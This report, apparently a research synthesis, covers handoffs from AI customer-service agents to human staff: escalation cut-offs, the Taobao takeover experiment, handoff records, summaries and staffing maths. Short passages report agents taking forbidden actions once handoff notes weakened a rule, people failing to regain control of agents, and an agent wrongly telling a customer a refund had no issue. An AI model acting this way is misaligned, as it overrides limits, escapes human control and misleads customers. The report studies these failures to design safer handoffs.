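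The agents passed more conflicted tasks in all five set-ups, but GPT-5.5 passed 12 fewer routine retail tasks. Chen and colleagues say the mixed totals support using stricter control selectively. But that doesn't explain the drop in routine tasks, because the router sent only conflicted retail tasks to the stricter path. Chance may also account for some of the gains. In the first retail set-up, only 29 of the 244 runs on conflicted tasks took the stricter path.

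The checks take time. In eight retail tasks that went from failing to passing, the average session grew from 36 to 74 seconds and the number of tool calls doubled, though customers sent only slightly more messages. Because the model checks its own work, it can also miss the same mistake twice. No staff took part, so the test can't show whether a check is better than a handoff. A deployer could combine the two by handing over when the check finds a problem that the agent can't resolve.

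### Estimating the loss and the chance of error

Rough figures for L and a are often enough to apply a cost rule. The most common practical objection to such a rule is that firms rarely know either figure exactly. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. If the cut-off is 80%, the agent answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

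The cut-off for expensive mistakes also depends little on the exact loss. If the flight mistake costs $300 instead of $600, the cut-off rises from 3.7% to 4.3%, and if it costs $1,200, the cut-off falls to 3.3%. For mistakes this expensive, the staff error rate matters more, so the deployer should audit staff as well. For cheap mistakes, the cut-off is more sensitive to the loss, but choosing wrongly costs less.

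A firm can estimate L from its own records. For a wrong delivery date, it might add $8 for the repeat call, $5 for a $10 credit that half of the customers receive, and $27 for the 3% of customers who leave, each of whom would have brought in $900 of future profit, for a total of $40. Legal damages also belong in L. They are sometimes large, but they are rare, so a few months of refund records may contain none.

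Every cut-off implies a value for L, even if the firm never estimates one. If a handoff costs $4, staff get 3% of cases wrong and the agent hands over at a 20% chance of error, the firm is acting as if a mistake costs about $24. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that limits the share of cases the system may decline to classify. A firm with a fixed number of staff could set such a limit, but it should still work out the implied loss and check whether it is plausible.

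To estimate a, the firm can have people review a random sample of the conversations the agent kept, separately for each kind of request. If they find 10 mistakes in 200 flight changes, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%, which is too wide to tell whether the true rate is above the 3.7% cut-off. With 50 mistakes in 1,000, the interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%, which is just enough to justify sending these requests to staff.

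The sample has to include conversations in which the agent was confident, because if people review only what the agent hands over, nobody discovers its confident mistakes. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the same bias in systems where people see only the posts that software has selected for them. Saketos and colleagues show that the bias can sustain itself. After a few lucky results, a system can overestimate its accuracy at a given confidence level, stop sending those cases to people, and never get the evidence that would correct the estimate. They use a cautious estimate of accuracy instead, so the system hands over more cases until enough reviews come in. A firm that can review conversations afterwards can audit them instead, which doesn't keep customers waiting.

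Audited conversations can also help the agent decide when to escalate. When the assistant in *LoMASA* could look up eight past cases, the accuracy of its escalation decisions rose from 72% to 90%.

The firm has recontact and refund data for every conversation, so it can use them to spot changes in the error rate between audits. Neither measures the error rate directly, but the firm can partly correct for this by auditing some conversations that led to a recontact and some that didn't. Suppose 20% of customers come back, the agent was wrong in 30% of those conversations, and it was wrong in 2% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 7.6%, and about a fifth of the mistakes would be in conversations that led to no recontact.

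## Can a person repair the conversation after taking over?

Staff who take over a conversation can usually fix a problem the AI agent could not handle, but they do much worse once the customer is angry. The best evidence is a field experiment on Taobao. Wang and colleagues compared chats that began with an AI agent to similar chats that a person handled from the start.

### The Taobao experiment

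The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Both groups were remote gig workers paid per chat, and they typically had about three chats open at once.

The agent took only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. It used the customer's orders and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked follow-up questions and then applied one of Taobao's standard procedures. It wrote to customers itself, whereas the AI in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another Alibaba experiment, suggested replies to staff.

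Two monitoring programs followed every chat alongside the supervising worker. One tracked whether the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could do, and the other checked for signs of frustration. A worker who took over, whether after an alarm or unprompted, had to finish the chat.

Among the chats that were simple enough for the agent, those in the supervised group were about 15% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The recontact rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rate rose by 2.5 points, which was statistically significant, so the agent probably left a few more problems unsolved.

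The supervising workers' other chats were 1.8% shorter and customers rated them 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. These chats were 94% of the total, so the average rating across all chats did not fall.

### Four kinds of chat

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether the worker took over and, if so, what led to it. They paired each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The pairs matched on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, among other things.

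| How the worker took over | Chats | Length | Recontact rate | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a technical problem | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm for the customer's emotion | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

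The paper reports changes in chat length as logarithms and presents them directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The table shows the converted values. For example, a coefficient of 0.408 means a chat is e^0.408 = 1.50 times as long, a 50% increase, and a coefficient of −0.646 means a 48% decrease.

When the problem was technical, customers ended up about as satisfied, and about as likely to come back, as if a person had served them throughout. But their chats took 21% longer, which is about a minute and a half on the platform's average chat of 7 minutes 42 seconds. Customers spent some of that time with the AI agent before the takeover, so it is not all extra work for staff.

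Chats with an emotional alarm took about 50% longer, and customers contacted the company again more often and gave much lower ratings. When workers stepped in before any alarm, ratings still fell, but the recontact rate did not rise and may have fallen.

### Why late takeovers went badly

Angry customers had spent longer with the agent. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that the worker took over after about seven exchanges when the alarm was emotional, about three when it was technical, and between three and four when the worker stepped in before any alarm. The customer's messages had usually been turning more negative for a while before the frustration monitor raised an alarm.

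Workers also sent slightly fewer messages after an emotional alarm, averaging 8.9 compared with about 10 in the other takeovers. A language model scored their messages lower for asking questions, offering solutions and taking the initiative, but about the same for empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as hard to save and so put less effort into them.

One fewer message seems too small a difference to explain a drop of almost a full rating point, so pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but for the kind of chats the agent handled, they were paid by the number of chats, regardless of who finished them. A long chat with an angry customer therefore paid poorly for the time it took, and a good recovery seems to have earned nothing extra.

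A more basic problem with using the table to measure the effect of timing is that the chats that triggered an alarm were not chosen at random, even though Alibaba randomly chose which workers had the agent. The matching used what was known at the start of each chat, before customers became angry. Every chat with an emotional alarm therefore had a customer who became frustrated, while many of the matched chats had customers who stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have become angry with a person too, which probably makes the effect of a late takeover look worse than it was.

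The comparison between early and late takeovers also rests on few ratings, with 418 rated chats for the cases in which the worker stepped in first and 446 for the emotional alarms, counting both halves of each pair. A gap as large as the one between the two rating drops, 0.52 and 0.93 points, would arise by chance about one time in nine. The gap in recontact rates is much larger than chance would explain. Workers may also have chosen to step into chats that looked easy to save.

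The experiment also doesn't measure what a takeover adds, because it compares takeovers with chats handled entirely by a person and has no group in which a struggling AI agent continued alone. Customers whose chats set off an emotional alarm might have been even less happy if no worker had taken over.

A deployer could test the timing of takeovers. In chats where a customer becomes mildly frustrated, the system could send half to staff at the first sign and leave the rest with the agent until the usual alarm. If early takeovers led to fewer recontacts, the deployer could weigh that benefit against the extra handoffs. The test would also show whether the Taobao pattern holds for newer models. The agent in the experiment used a 2024 model, and a better one might fail less often, or might keep a customer talking longer before anyone notices a problem.

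### Ratings fell even when nobody took over

Chats that the agent finished alone were about half as long as those that a person handled, and customers were no more likely to come back, but these chats were rated 0.86 points lower. Weighting each group's rating change by its share of chats gives an overall drop of about 0.45 points, about two thirds of which came from chats without a takeover. Better handoffs would therefore have prevented only a minority of the drop.

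Here, selection should have raised the ratings, because neither the monitors nor the worker saw anything wrong in these chats, so they should have been easier than average. Wang and colleagues think the low ratings were probably due to how the agent communicated, because the recontact rate did not change. Some customers may instead have gotten a poor answer and given up. Either way, a deployer that looks only at conversations with a handoff will miss much of the dissatisfaction.

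### What the person taking over can do

A worker who takes over has to solve the original problem and deal with the annoyance the agent caused. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that an explanation helps people recover from the practical side of a failure, an expression of regret helps with the emotional side, and the two work best together. That fits what happened on Taobao, where workers were as empathetic with angry customers as with others but offered them fewer solutions.

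The review also cites a study in which an AI's apology worked better than a person's when the failure had a technical or outside cause, and worse when it seemed to be an internal or human mistake. An agent that cannot reach the order system might therefore do better to apologise itself before handing the customer over. If the agent has given wrong information, the worker should probably apologise and correct it.

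Some damage may last whatever the worker does. Customer Experience Dive reported on a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Liveops, a company that supplies customer service staff. More than a third said they lose trust in a brand when automated support fails, even if a person later solves the problem. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People's survey answers can be harsher than their behaviour, and the technical takeovers on Taobao left ratings unchanged. But a rating covers only one chat, and neither the experiment nor the surveys tracked whether customers kept buying.

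### A refund that was 55 short

One chat in the Taobao paper shows what a worker needs to know when taking over. A customer who had paid 653 asked why the refund was 598. The agent apologised without answering. When the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, the agent followed its standard procedure and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue.

A worker took over at that point. The customer complained again and asked where the money was. The worker asked whether an order number was correct, and the customer confirmed it and repeated the price. The worker then found that the missing 55 was a service fee the customer had left out of the refund request, and refunded it. The customer thanked the worker twice.

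The repair worked, but the customer had to repeat a question that was already in the chat record. A short handoff record could have prevented much of this repetition.

| Field | What the record could have contained |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer wants the missing 55 |
| Facts checked | The firm processed the refund request |
| Facts not checked | The customer says the price was 653 and the refund 598, and has sent a screenshot |
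| Actions taken | The agent has done nothing about the missing 55 |
| What the agent told the customer | There is no issue with the refund |
| Promises | None |
| Reason for handoff | The agent could not explain the difference |

With this record, the worker could have opened by acknowledging the 55 and correcting the agent's answer. The entry for what the agent told the customer is easy to leave out because it is neither a fact about the order nor an action. Without it, a worker may unknowingly contradict the agent, leaving the customer to work out which is right.

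### What the record has to get right

Xu proposes passing on the full conversation, the customer's first request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent failed and a summary of why the handoff happened. That list covers most of the refund record, but it has no separate place for promises or for marking which facts the agent has checked and which it has only been told.

On phone calls, the record should say which details came from the speech recogniser and whether they matched the database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that speech recognisers often got customers' names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses wrong, which are the details a worker would use to find the account. If the record gives a wrong order number without this information, the worker may spend the first minute searching for an order that does not exist. The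 record should also say whether the customer has passed the identity check, because having to repeat security or account details was one of the main complaints about handoffs in the Liveops survey.

Half-finished actions cause trouble. Suppose the agent requests a refund and the payment system does not reply in time. If the record shows "refund issued", the worker may tell the customer to wait for money that isn't coming. If it shows "refund failed", the worker may issue a second refund. The record should show the result as unknown until the payment system provides the status.

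The agent must also stop acting once the worker takes over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 failures in people's dealings with AI agents, and in 42 of them somebody tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control. A deployer can prevent this by cutting off the agent's access to tools and cancelling its scheduled actions as soon as the worker takes over.

Promises need a definition because customer service conversations are full of polite offers. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an Airbnb system that takes notes for staff during live cases. They define a promise as a specific action that someone has said they will take after the conversation, such as calling the customer back. Offers that the customer turned out not to need don't count. Small differences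 in wording can change what the customer was told. Their summaries of Spanish conversations were more likely to miss solutions, which they attribute partly to verb forms such as "enviaré" (I will send) and "enviaría" (I would send).

Knowing the reason for the handoff helps the worker decide where to start. A customer who needs a bigger refund than the agent may give is waiting for a decision, while one who has disputed the agent's answer three times needs a new answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format in which software logs every handoff, review and change with its reason and evidence. The format has separate entries for an agent that declines to decide and one that times out. The protocol is a draft, and its test suite checks whether different programs exchange the records correctly, not whether staff work better with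 them.

### How summaries lose things

A worker on a live call has little time to read, so many systems use a language model to write a summary. At Airbnb, human reviewers compared such summaries with staff-written notes, using the share of yes-or-no checks passed as the score.

| Language | Complete: AI | Complete: staff | Truthful: AI | Truthful: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 68% | 92% | 80% |
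| French | 89% | 60% | 88% | 83% |
| Spanish | 84% | 59% | 90% | 78% |

The AI did better on every measure, but it still failed about one in ten truthfulness checks. Some of the French errors came from number words such as "quatre-vingt-quatre" (84), which literally means "four twenties four". Truthfulness scored higher with an automatic judge, which rated the summaries from Airbnb's trained models above 99% on another sample. In an expert's audit of 522 cases, however, the judge agreed with the expert slightly more often than the human reviewers did.

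Wu and colleagues then switched some sites to notes the system wrote during the conversation, while other sites kept summaries written at the end. Staff time per case fell by 3%, and by up to 9% in cases that involved three or more workers. Customers' scores for willingness to recommend Airbnb did not change. The sites were not chosen at random, and the notes passed between people, so the result may not carry over to a handoff from an AI agent. Still, the notes have to be ready before the customer reaches a person, which favours writing them during the conversation. Airbnb workers could correct a note on the screen, and the system kept the correction in later notes.

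Studies in which one AI takes over from another show in more detail what summaries leave out, though a person might notice gaps that a model misses. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), six models continued unfinished tasks, including changes to orders in a simulated shop. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task, depending on what it received.

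| What the model received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| The latest part of the conversation | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, decisions, actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state of the task | 85.3% |

The prose summary, the recent conversation and the structured record had the same length limit. Some prose summaries were cut short to fit, and some structured records had a small advantage in how they were prepared, but the structured record still did better on tasks where neither problem occurred. The largest improvement came from giving the model the correct current state, which suggests that working out what has happened is harder than acting on it. A deployer can supply much of that state from its own databases instead of having a model infer it from the conversation.

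A correct record does not guarantee a correct next step. In 19 of the tasks, the record showed that an address change was already complete, but two of the 114 runs that used the structured record repeated the change.

Summaries can also weaken a rule without deleting it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave AI agents office tasks in which an action was forbidden until a condition was met. In one example, a reviewing agent notes that a document cannot go to a supplier because the security team has not approved it. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality that can follow later, and the next agent asks to send the document. Ordinary handoff notes weakened the restriction in all 48 test runs, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 54% of them.

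The experiment made this more likely by instructing the receiving agent to trust the note and not to let mere cautions stop it. A person might have asked about the missing approval, but customer service has many such rules, and a worker with three chats open may treat "supervisor approval pending" as a minor detail. Sun and colleagues repaired a set of weakened notes by adding a clear label saying that the action must stop, the missing condition, who could meet it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. The label mattered most. When they left out only the label, the receiving agent recognised the restriction in just 41% of runs.

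Statements about feelings and causes are another weak point. In *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 410 one-sentence statements that an AI had written about simulated contact-centre conversations and judged 65 of them (16%) unsupported. The researchers had already removed statements on which the experts could not agree, which were mostly about what a customer felt or why the customer did something. In one, the AI called a customer frustrated when the customer had only written "I'm concerned". The statements answered business analysts' questions, so the rate may differ for handoff summaries. A handoff record can avoid the problem by quoting the customer.

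On voice calls, speech recognition errors add to the summariser's own mistakes. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a study that included medical conversations, AI summaries scored 2 to 5 points lower when the models worked from a speech recogniser's transcript instead of one written by a person.

For a short chat, the worker may do better to read the chat itself than a summary, since three exchanges take well under a minute to read. Summaries are more useful on phone calls, where the worker cannot skim the audio, and in long cases that have passed through several people, which is where Airbnb saved the most time. Even then, the worker should be able to open the original conversation when something in the summary looks odd.

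A good record may reduce the work of taking over more than it improves the outcome. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over unfinished work. Agents that received the full log of earlier work needed 57–59% fewer steps than those that had only the code, and agents that received notes needed 20–46% fewer. Both groups solved only slightly more tasks. Airbnb's notes also saved time without changing how customers felt about the company. A better record will probably shorten takeovers, but a deployer who wants fewer repeat contacts should probably have staff take over sooner.

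### Do customers still have to repeat themselves?

Customers report that staff often repair the conversation after taking over. In the Liveops survey, only 10% said handoffs from automated support to a person were always smooth, 38% said often, and 42% said sometimes. The biggest complaint was having to explain the problem again.

Managers rate handoffs more highly than customers do. According to Five9's *Why do customers keep repeating themselves*, 96% of business managers surveyed believed that their handoffs from AI to staff kept the necessary context, while 83% of consumers said they at least sometimes had to repeat themselves after a transfer. Five9 sells contact-centre software, so it benefits from reporting this gap. The two figures also measure different things, because managers described their own firm and consumers recalled every firm they had dealt with.

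Customers who have to repeat themselves can leave before a person takes over. Customer Experience Dive reports that in a survey of 1,001 US consumers by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, 60% said they would repeat themselves only once before abandoning an automated service, and another 11% said they would leave the first time. Real customers with a missing refund may be more persistent, but a customer who has already repeated the problem to the agent has probably used up most of their patience by the time a person asks for it again.

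Deployers can measure this without surveys by sampling handoffs and counting how often the worker asks for something the customer had already told the agent. In the refund chat, the worker asked the customer to confirm an order number, and the customer stated the price again. Some of these questions are legitimate, such as when the worker has to check a number that the recogniser may have misheard, so the count should separate checks from questions the record had already answered.

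### Does the worker understand what arrives?

Passing on the right information does not help if the worker never reads it or misunderstands it. There is little evidence on how much staff take in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues that feeling confident, or finding an explanation clear, does not show that a person has understood it. It suggests a "tested handover", among other designs, but supports its proposals with hypothetical cases, not experiments.

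A firm could run such a test in training or on a sample of live cases. After reading the record but before replying, the worker would state what the customer wants, what the agent has already done, and what it has promised. Comparing these answers with the full conversation would show whether mistakes come from a bad record or from a worker who misread a good one. The firm could then compare record formats by how often staff answer correctly and how long they take to read them.

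The worker can do a quicker check by starting with a restatement of the problem, such as "You paid 653 and got 598 back, and I'm finding out why." If the worker has misread the record, the customer can correct the mistake at once. This takes a few seconds and spares the customer from explaining the problem again. It fails when the customer agrees without listening, and it cannot reveal an action or promise that the customer does not know about. The worker still has to look for those in the firm's records.

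## How many staff must stand ready, and how does their work change?

A call centre whose AI agent hands over one call in five needs about a quarter as many staff on duty as one without. It needs more than a fifth because a small team needs proportionally more spare capacity to keep waits short. The share rises if the handed-over calls are long, if callers ring back, or if the AI agent fails on many calls at once.

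### From calls to staff numbers

Suppose a firm receives 600 calls an hour and each takes staff six minutes. Answering them all would take 60 hours of staff time. If the agent hands over 20% of calls, staff get 120 calls, or 12 hours of work, every hour. At 40% they get 24 hours of work, and if the agent goes down they get all 60.

Twelve people could do 12 hours of work in an hour only if each call began at the moment another ended. Real calls bunch together, so the firm needs spare staff. The standard tool for working out how many is the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait. If a is the hours of work arriving per hour and n is the number of staff:

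P(wait) = X / (S + X)

X = aⁿ / (n! × (1 − a/n))

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!

The average wait is P(wait) × T / (n − a), where T is the average call length. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently, that their lengths vary randomly around the average, and that nobody hangs up. For 12 hours of work per hour, it gives these results:

| Staff on duty | Callers who wait | Average wait |
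|---|---|---|
| 12 | Everyone, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 13 | 70% | 4 min 14 s |
| 14 | 48% | 1 min 27 s |
| 15 | 32% | 38 s |
| 16 | 20% | 18 s |
| 17 | 13% | 9 s |

Many call centres aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Sixteen people are the smallest team that meets this target here. The same target gives the following numbers for the other handoff rates:

| Share of calls that reach staff | Hours of work per hour | Staff needed | Share of time spent on calls |
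|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| 40% | 24 | 29 | 83% |
| 100% (agent down) | 60 | 67 | 90% |

A quick approximation is to add the square root of the workload to the workload, which gives 15.5, 28.9 and 67.7. This is a version of square-root safety staffing. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (Zan, Hasenbein and Morton, 2013) uses that method to weigh staffing costs against the chance of a wait. A firm that accepts longer waits can add less than the full square root.

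These counts include only people on the phones. If breaks, training and sickness take up 30% of paid time, the firm has to schedule 23 people to have 16 on duty. Chat needs a different calculation because one worker often handles several chats at once.

### Longer calls and repeat callers

The calls that reach staff are probably harder than average. If handed-over calls take 7.2 minutes each, 20% longer than expected, the workload rises from 12 hours to 14.4. With 16 people on duty, the average wait rises from 18 seconds to 2 minutes 40 seconds. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes the same effect among doctors who check an AI's diagnoses. When these doctors are nearly fully occupied, a small slowdown makes waits much longer, even in larger teams.

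If handed-over calls take nine minutes, the workload is 18 hours and the firm needs 23 people. For the overall average to be six minutes, the 480 calls the agent keeps must average 5.25 minutes, so the agent contains 80% of the calls but removes only 70% of the work. A business case that multiplies the containment rate by the current number of staff will overstate the saving.

Some callers also call back. If 10% of the 480 callers the agent keeps call again and reach a person, they add 48 calls and 4.8 hours of work. That brings the total to 16.8 hours, which 16 people can never finish. A staffing plan based only on the recorded handoff rate leaves out this extra work from handoffs the agent missed.

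*Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) points out that two standard models, Erlang C and the square-root rule, ignore people who hang up and call again, although such calls are common in real data. Accounting for these calls is difficult because their number depends on how many staff are on duty.

A related model, Erlang A, allows callers to hang up but assumes that they never call back, so it counts each abandoned call as work that no longer needs doing. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) compares it with a model that includes returning callers, using data from a call centre for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the worst case, Erlang A recommended 84% fewer staff than the other model. People who need food benefits have little choice but to call again, so the error is probably smaller for a shop, where some customers give up for good. This reduces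 the workload, but the firm may lose their business.

### When the failures arrive together

All the figures so far assume that handoffs arrive independently, but an agent's failures often cluster because one cause can affect thousands of conversations. A price change that nobody added to the agent's instructions, or a model update that makes it less confident, could double the handoff rate within minutes.

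Suppose the handoff rate jumps from 20% to 40% for an hour while 16 people are on duty. They can finish 160 calls an hour, but 240 arrive. After an hour, 80 callers are waiting, and the last of them will wait another half hour. When the rate returns to normal, staff can take only 40 extra calls an hour, so the backlog takes two more hours to clear.

A complete outage is much worse. In half an hour, 300 callers arrive and staff answer 80 of them. The remaining 220 would take five and a half hours to clear if they all stayed on the line.

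A firm could keep 29 people on duty at all times to cover a 40% handoff rate. At $30 an hour per person, the extra 13 people would cost $390 an hour, or $3.25 for each call handed over on a normal day. Keeping 67 people ready for an outage would remove most of the reason for having an AI agent. A cheaper plan is to offer callbacks, since the 220 calls amount to 22 hours of work that other trained employees could share. Callbacks work for a billing question but not for a stolen card, so the firm also needs a way to put urgent calls first.

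Borrowing staff from another team is unreliable when both teams tend to be busy at the same time. Zan and colleagues show that the right staffing levels for several teams can depend heavily on whether their busy periods coincide. Suppose a card team and a loan team are each overloaded on 5% of days. If the causes are unrelated, both are overloaded on the same day about once a year. If both teams take handoffs from the same agent and every overload comes from a fault in its model, this happens about 18 days a year, and on those days neither team has anyone to lend.

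### AI that helps staff

The best-known productivity figures come from AI that suggests replies to staff, who still handle the conversations themselves. These figures don't show what happens when a firm replaces staff with agents, because agents change how many conversations reach people.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 chat support staff at a business software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses. An AI assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and staff could ignore it. Managers gave staff access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the study could compare those who had the tool with those who did not yet have it.

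Staff with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. Their chats were 8.5% shorter, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction barely changed. The rollout was not random, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects in a pilot of about 50 people in which the firm randomly chose who got the assistant.

Novices gained far more from the assistant than experienced staff did. People in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, compared with an average of about two before the assistant arrived, while people with more than a year of experience did not solve any more. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not improve significantly, and they solved a slightly smaller share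 of their problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues) found a wider gap at Alibaba, in a four-week experiment with 5,940 first-year Taobao staff in early 2024. A randomly chosen 2,895 of them got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. On average, staff with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points out of five, and the recontact rate within three days did not change.

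The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of staff with the lowest previous ratings. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and recontacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. The tendency of extreme scores to drift back to the average can't explain this, because the comparison is with similar staff who had no access.

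The top staff seem to have done worse because the tool changed how they worked. They spent more time away from each chat, often starting new ones. They also replied more slowly in the later stages, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. This explanation fits the data, though the experiment did not test it separately.

The third study, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Management Science, 2026), took place at an American meal-delivery company, where Zhang and Narayandas introduced a tool that suggests replies to staff on staggered dates. It covered 138 staff and more than 250,000 conversations over a year, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary from Harvard Business School AI Institute. Staff replied 22% faster with the tool, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. The estimated cut in reply time for a brand-new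 employee was about 70%.

Gains of this size save far fewer staff than an agent does. The agent cut the team from 67 to 16, and an assistant that made the handed-over calls 8.5% shorter could then cut it to 15. But the agent's saving depends on how many conversations it can handle. On Taobao, where only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the agent, the average length of all chats fell by just 3.2%.

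### What this means for a team with only hard cases

None of these studies covered a team that receives only the cases an AI agent could not handle, but their results give some reason to doubt that an assistant would make such a team much faster or better.

A firm would naturally put its best people on the hardest cases, but they gained least from the assistants. The Alibaba study covered only staff in their first year, so its result may differ for veterans. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also saw small losses in quality among their most skilled staff, who still used the suggestions more over time. A firm could make the tool optional for its strongest staff and track how often their customers contact the firm again, because faster replies would hide a loss in quality.

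Rare problems are a partial exception. In the software company's chats, the assistant cut the time spent by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. Staff had little practice with the moderately rare topics, but the assistant had enough past chats to learn from. An escalation team would see more of these topics, so the assistant might help it more than it helped staff on average. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too few past examples.

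Better wording also can't solve a problem that staff have no power to fix. Ni and colleagues suggest that recontacts at Alibaba stayed the same because the tool gave staff no new solutions or authority. In the meal-delivery experiment, the assistant helped when customers wanted to cancel, but barely improved the mood of people complaining again about the same problem, such as late deliveries. Many customers handed over to staff are in that position. Letting staff approve a larger refund or stop a recurring delivery fault could help these customers more than any suggested reply.

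When staff using the assistant replied very quickly to customers who had just come from a failed chatbot, the customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slightly slower replies improved the customers' mood. Staff might remove this suspicion without replying more slowly if they open with a specific remark about the customer's case.

### Practice, strain and pay

Staff who never answer ordinary questions may lose the ability to do so, which matters most when the agent goes down. The evidence is mostly indirect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI assistant they studied stopped working, staff still finished chats faster than they had before they first used it. The advantage grew with months of exposure, and it appeared among staff who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates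 are rough.

That is good news for assistants, but it probably doesn't extend to agents, because those staff were still holding the conversations themselves and could see how customers reacted to each suggestion. A person who supervises an agent, or who sees only the calls it hands off, gets much less practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research in which people who followed GPS directions learned less about an area than people who used a map.

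New employees have the most to lose when an agent takes the easy questions, because they then start on the difficult ones. At the software company, unassisted staff handled a normal mix of questions and went from solving about 1.8 problems per hour to about 2.5 in eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates suggesting that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, so this problem is constant.

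One remedy is to send a random 5% of the agent's calls to staff. In the example, that adds 24 calls an hour and raises the team from 16 people to 19. The expense is considerable, but the calls keep staff in practice for an outage and let new hires start with easier work. The firm can also use them to measure how often staff get routine requests wrong, which it needs to know to set the agent's handoff cut-off.

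Staff who handle only the hard cases also meet angry customers more often. Suppose 3% of the 600 callers are angry, and the agent hands all 18 of them over. With 67 people answering every call, each would meet an angry caller about once every four hours. With 16 people taking only the handoffs, each would meet one about every 53 minutes, not counting callers the agent has annoyed.

AI assistants seem to ease this strain. At the software company, customers wrote more politely to staff who had one, and their requests for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Among staff with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%. The effect on turnover is less certain than the other two, because the firm may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay.

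Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked staff at the meal-delivery company to rate their mood every day. People who worked only on chat were happier once they had the assistant. People who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no assistant, became less happy on the days they did that work. Zhang and Narayandas think the assistant had raised their expectations. The assistant also made very good days rarer, and staff said in interviews that they felt rewarded when they solved a customer's problem themselves. The estimated effects are very large for a seven-point scale, so their direction is more believable than their size.

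Pay can add to the strain. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of staff pay, and the bonus targets included chats per hour. A worker who moves from six-minute calls to nine-minute calls can finish at most 6.7 an hour instead of 10. Unless the firm resets the target, it cuts the pay of the people doing the hardest work or pushes them to rush.

### Firms that cut staff

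Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that partly reversed a plan to do without new support staff. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant's share of the work still kept growing, and in November 2025 the company put its work at the equivalent of 853 staff.

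In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, said its assessment had been wrong, and let the staff keep their jobs.

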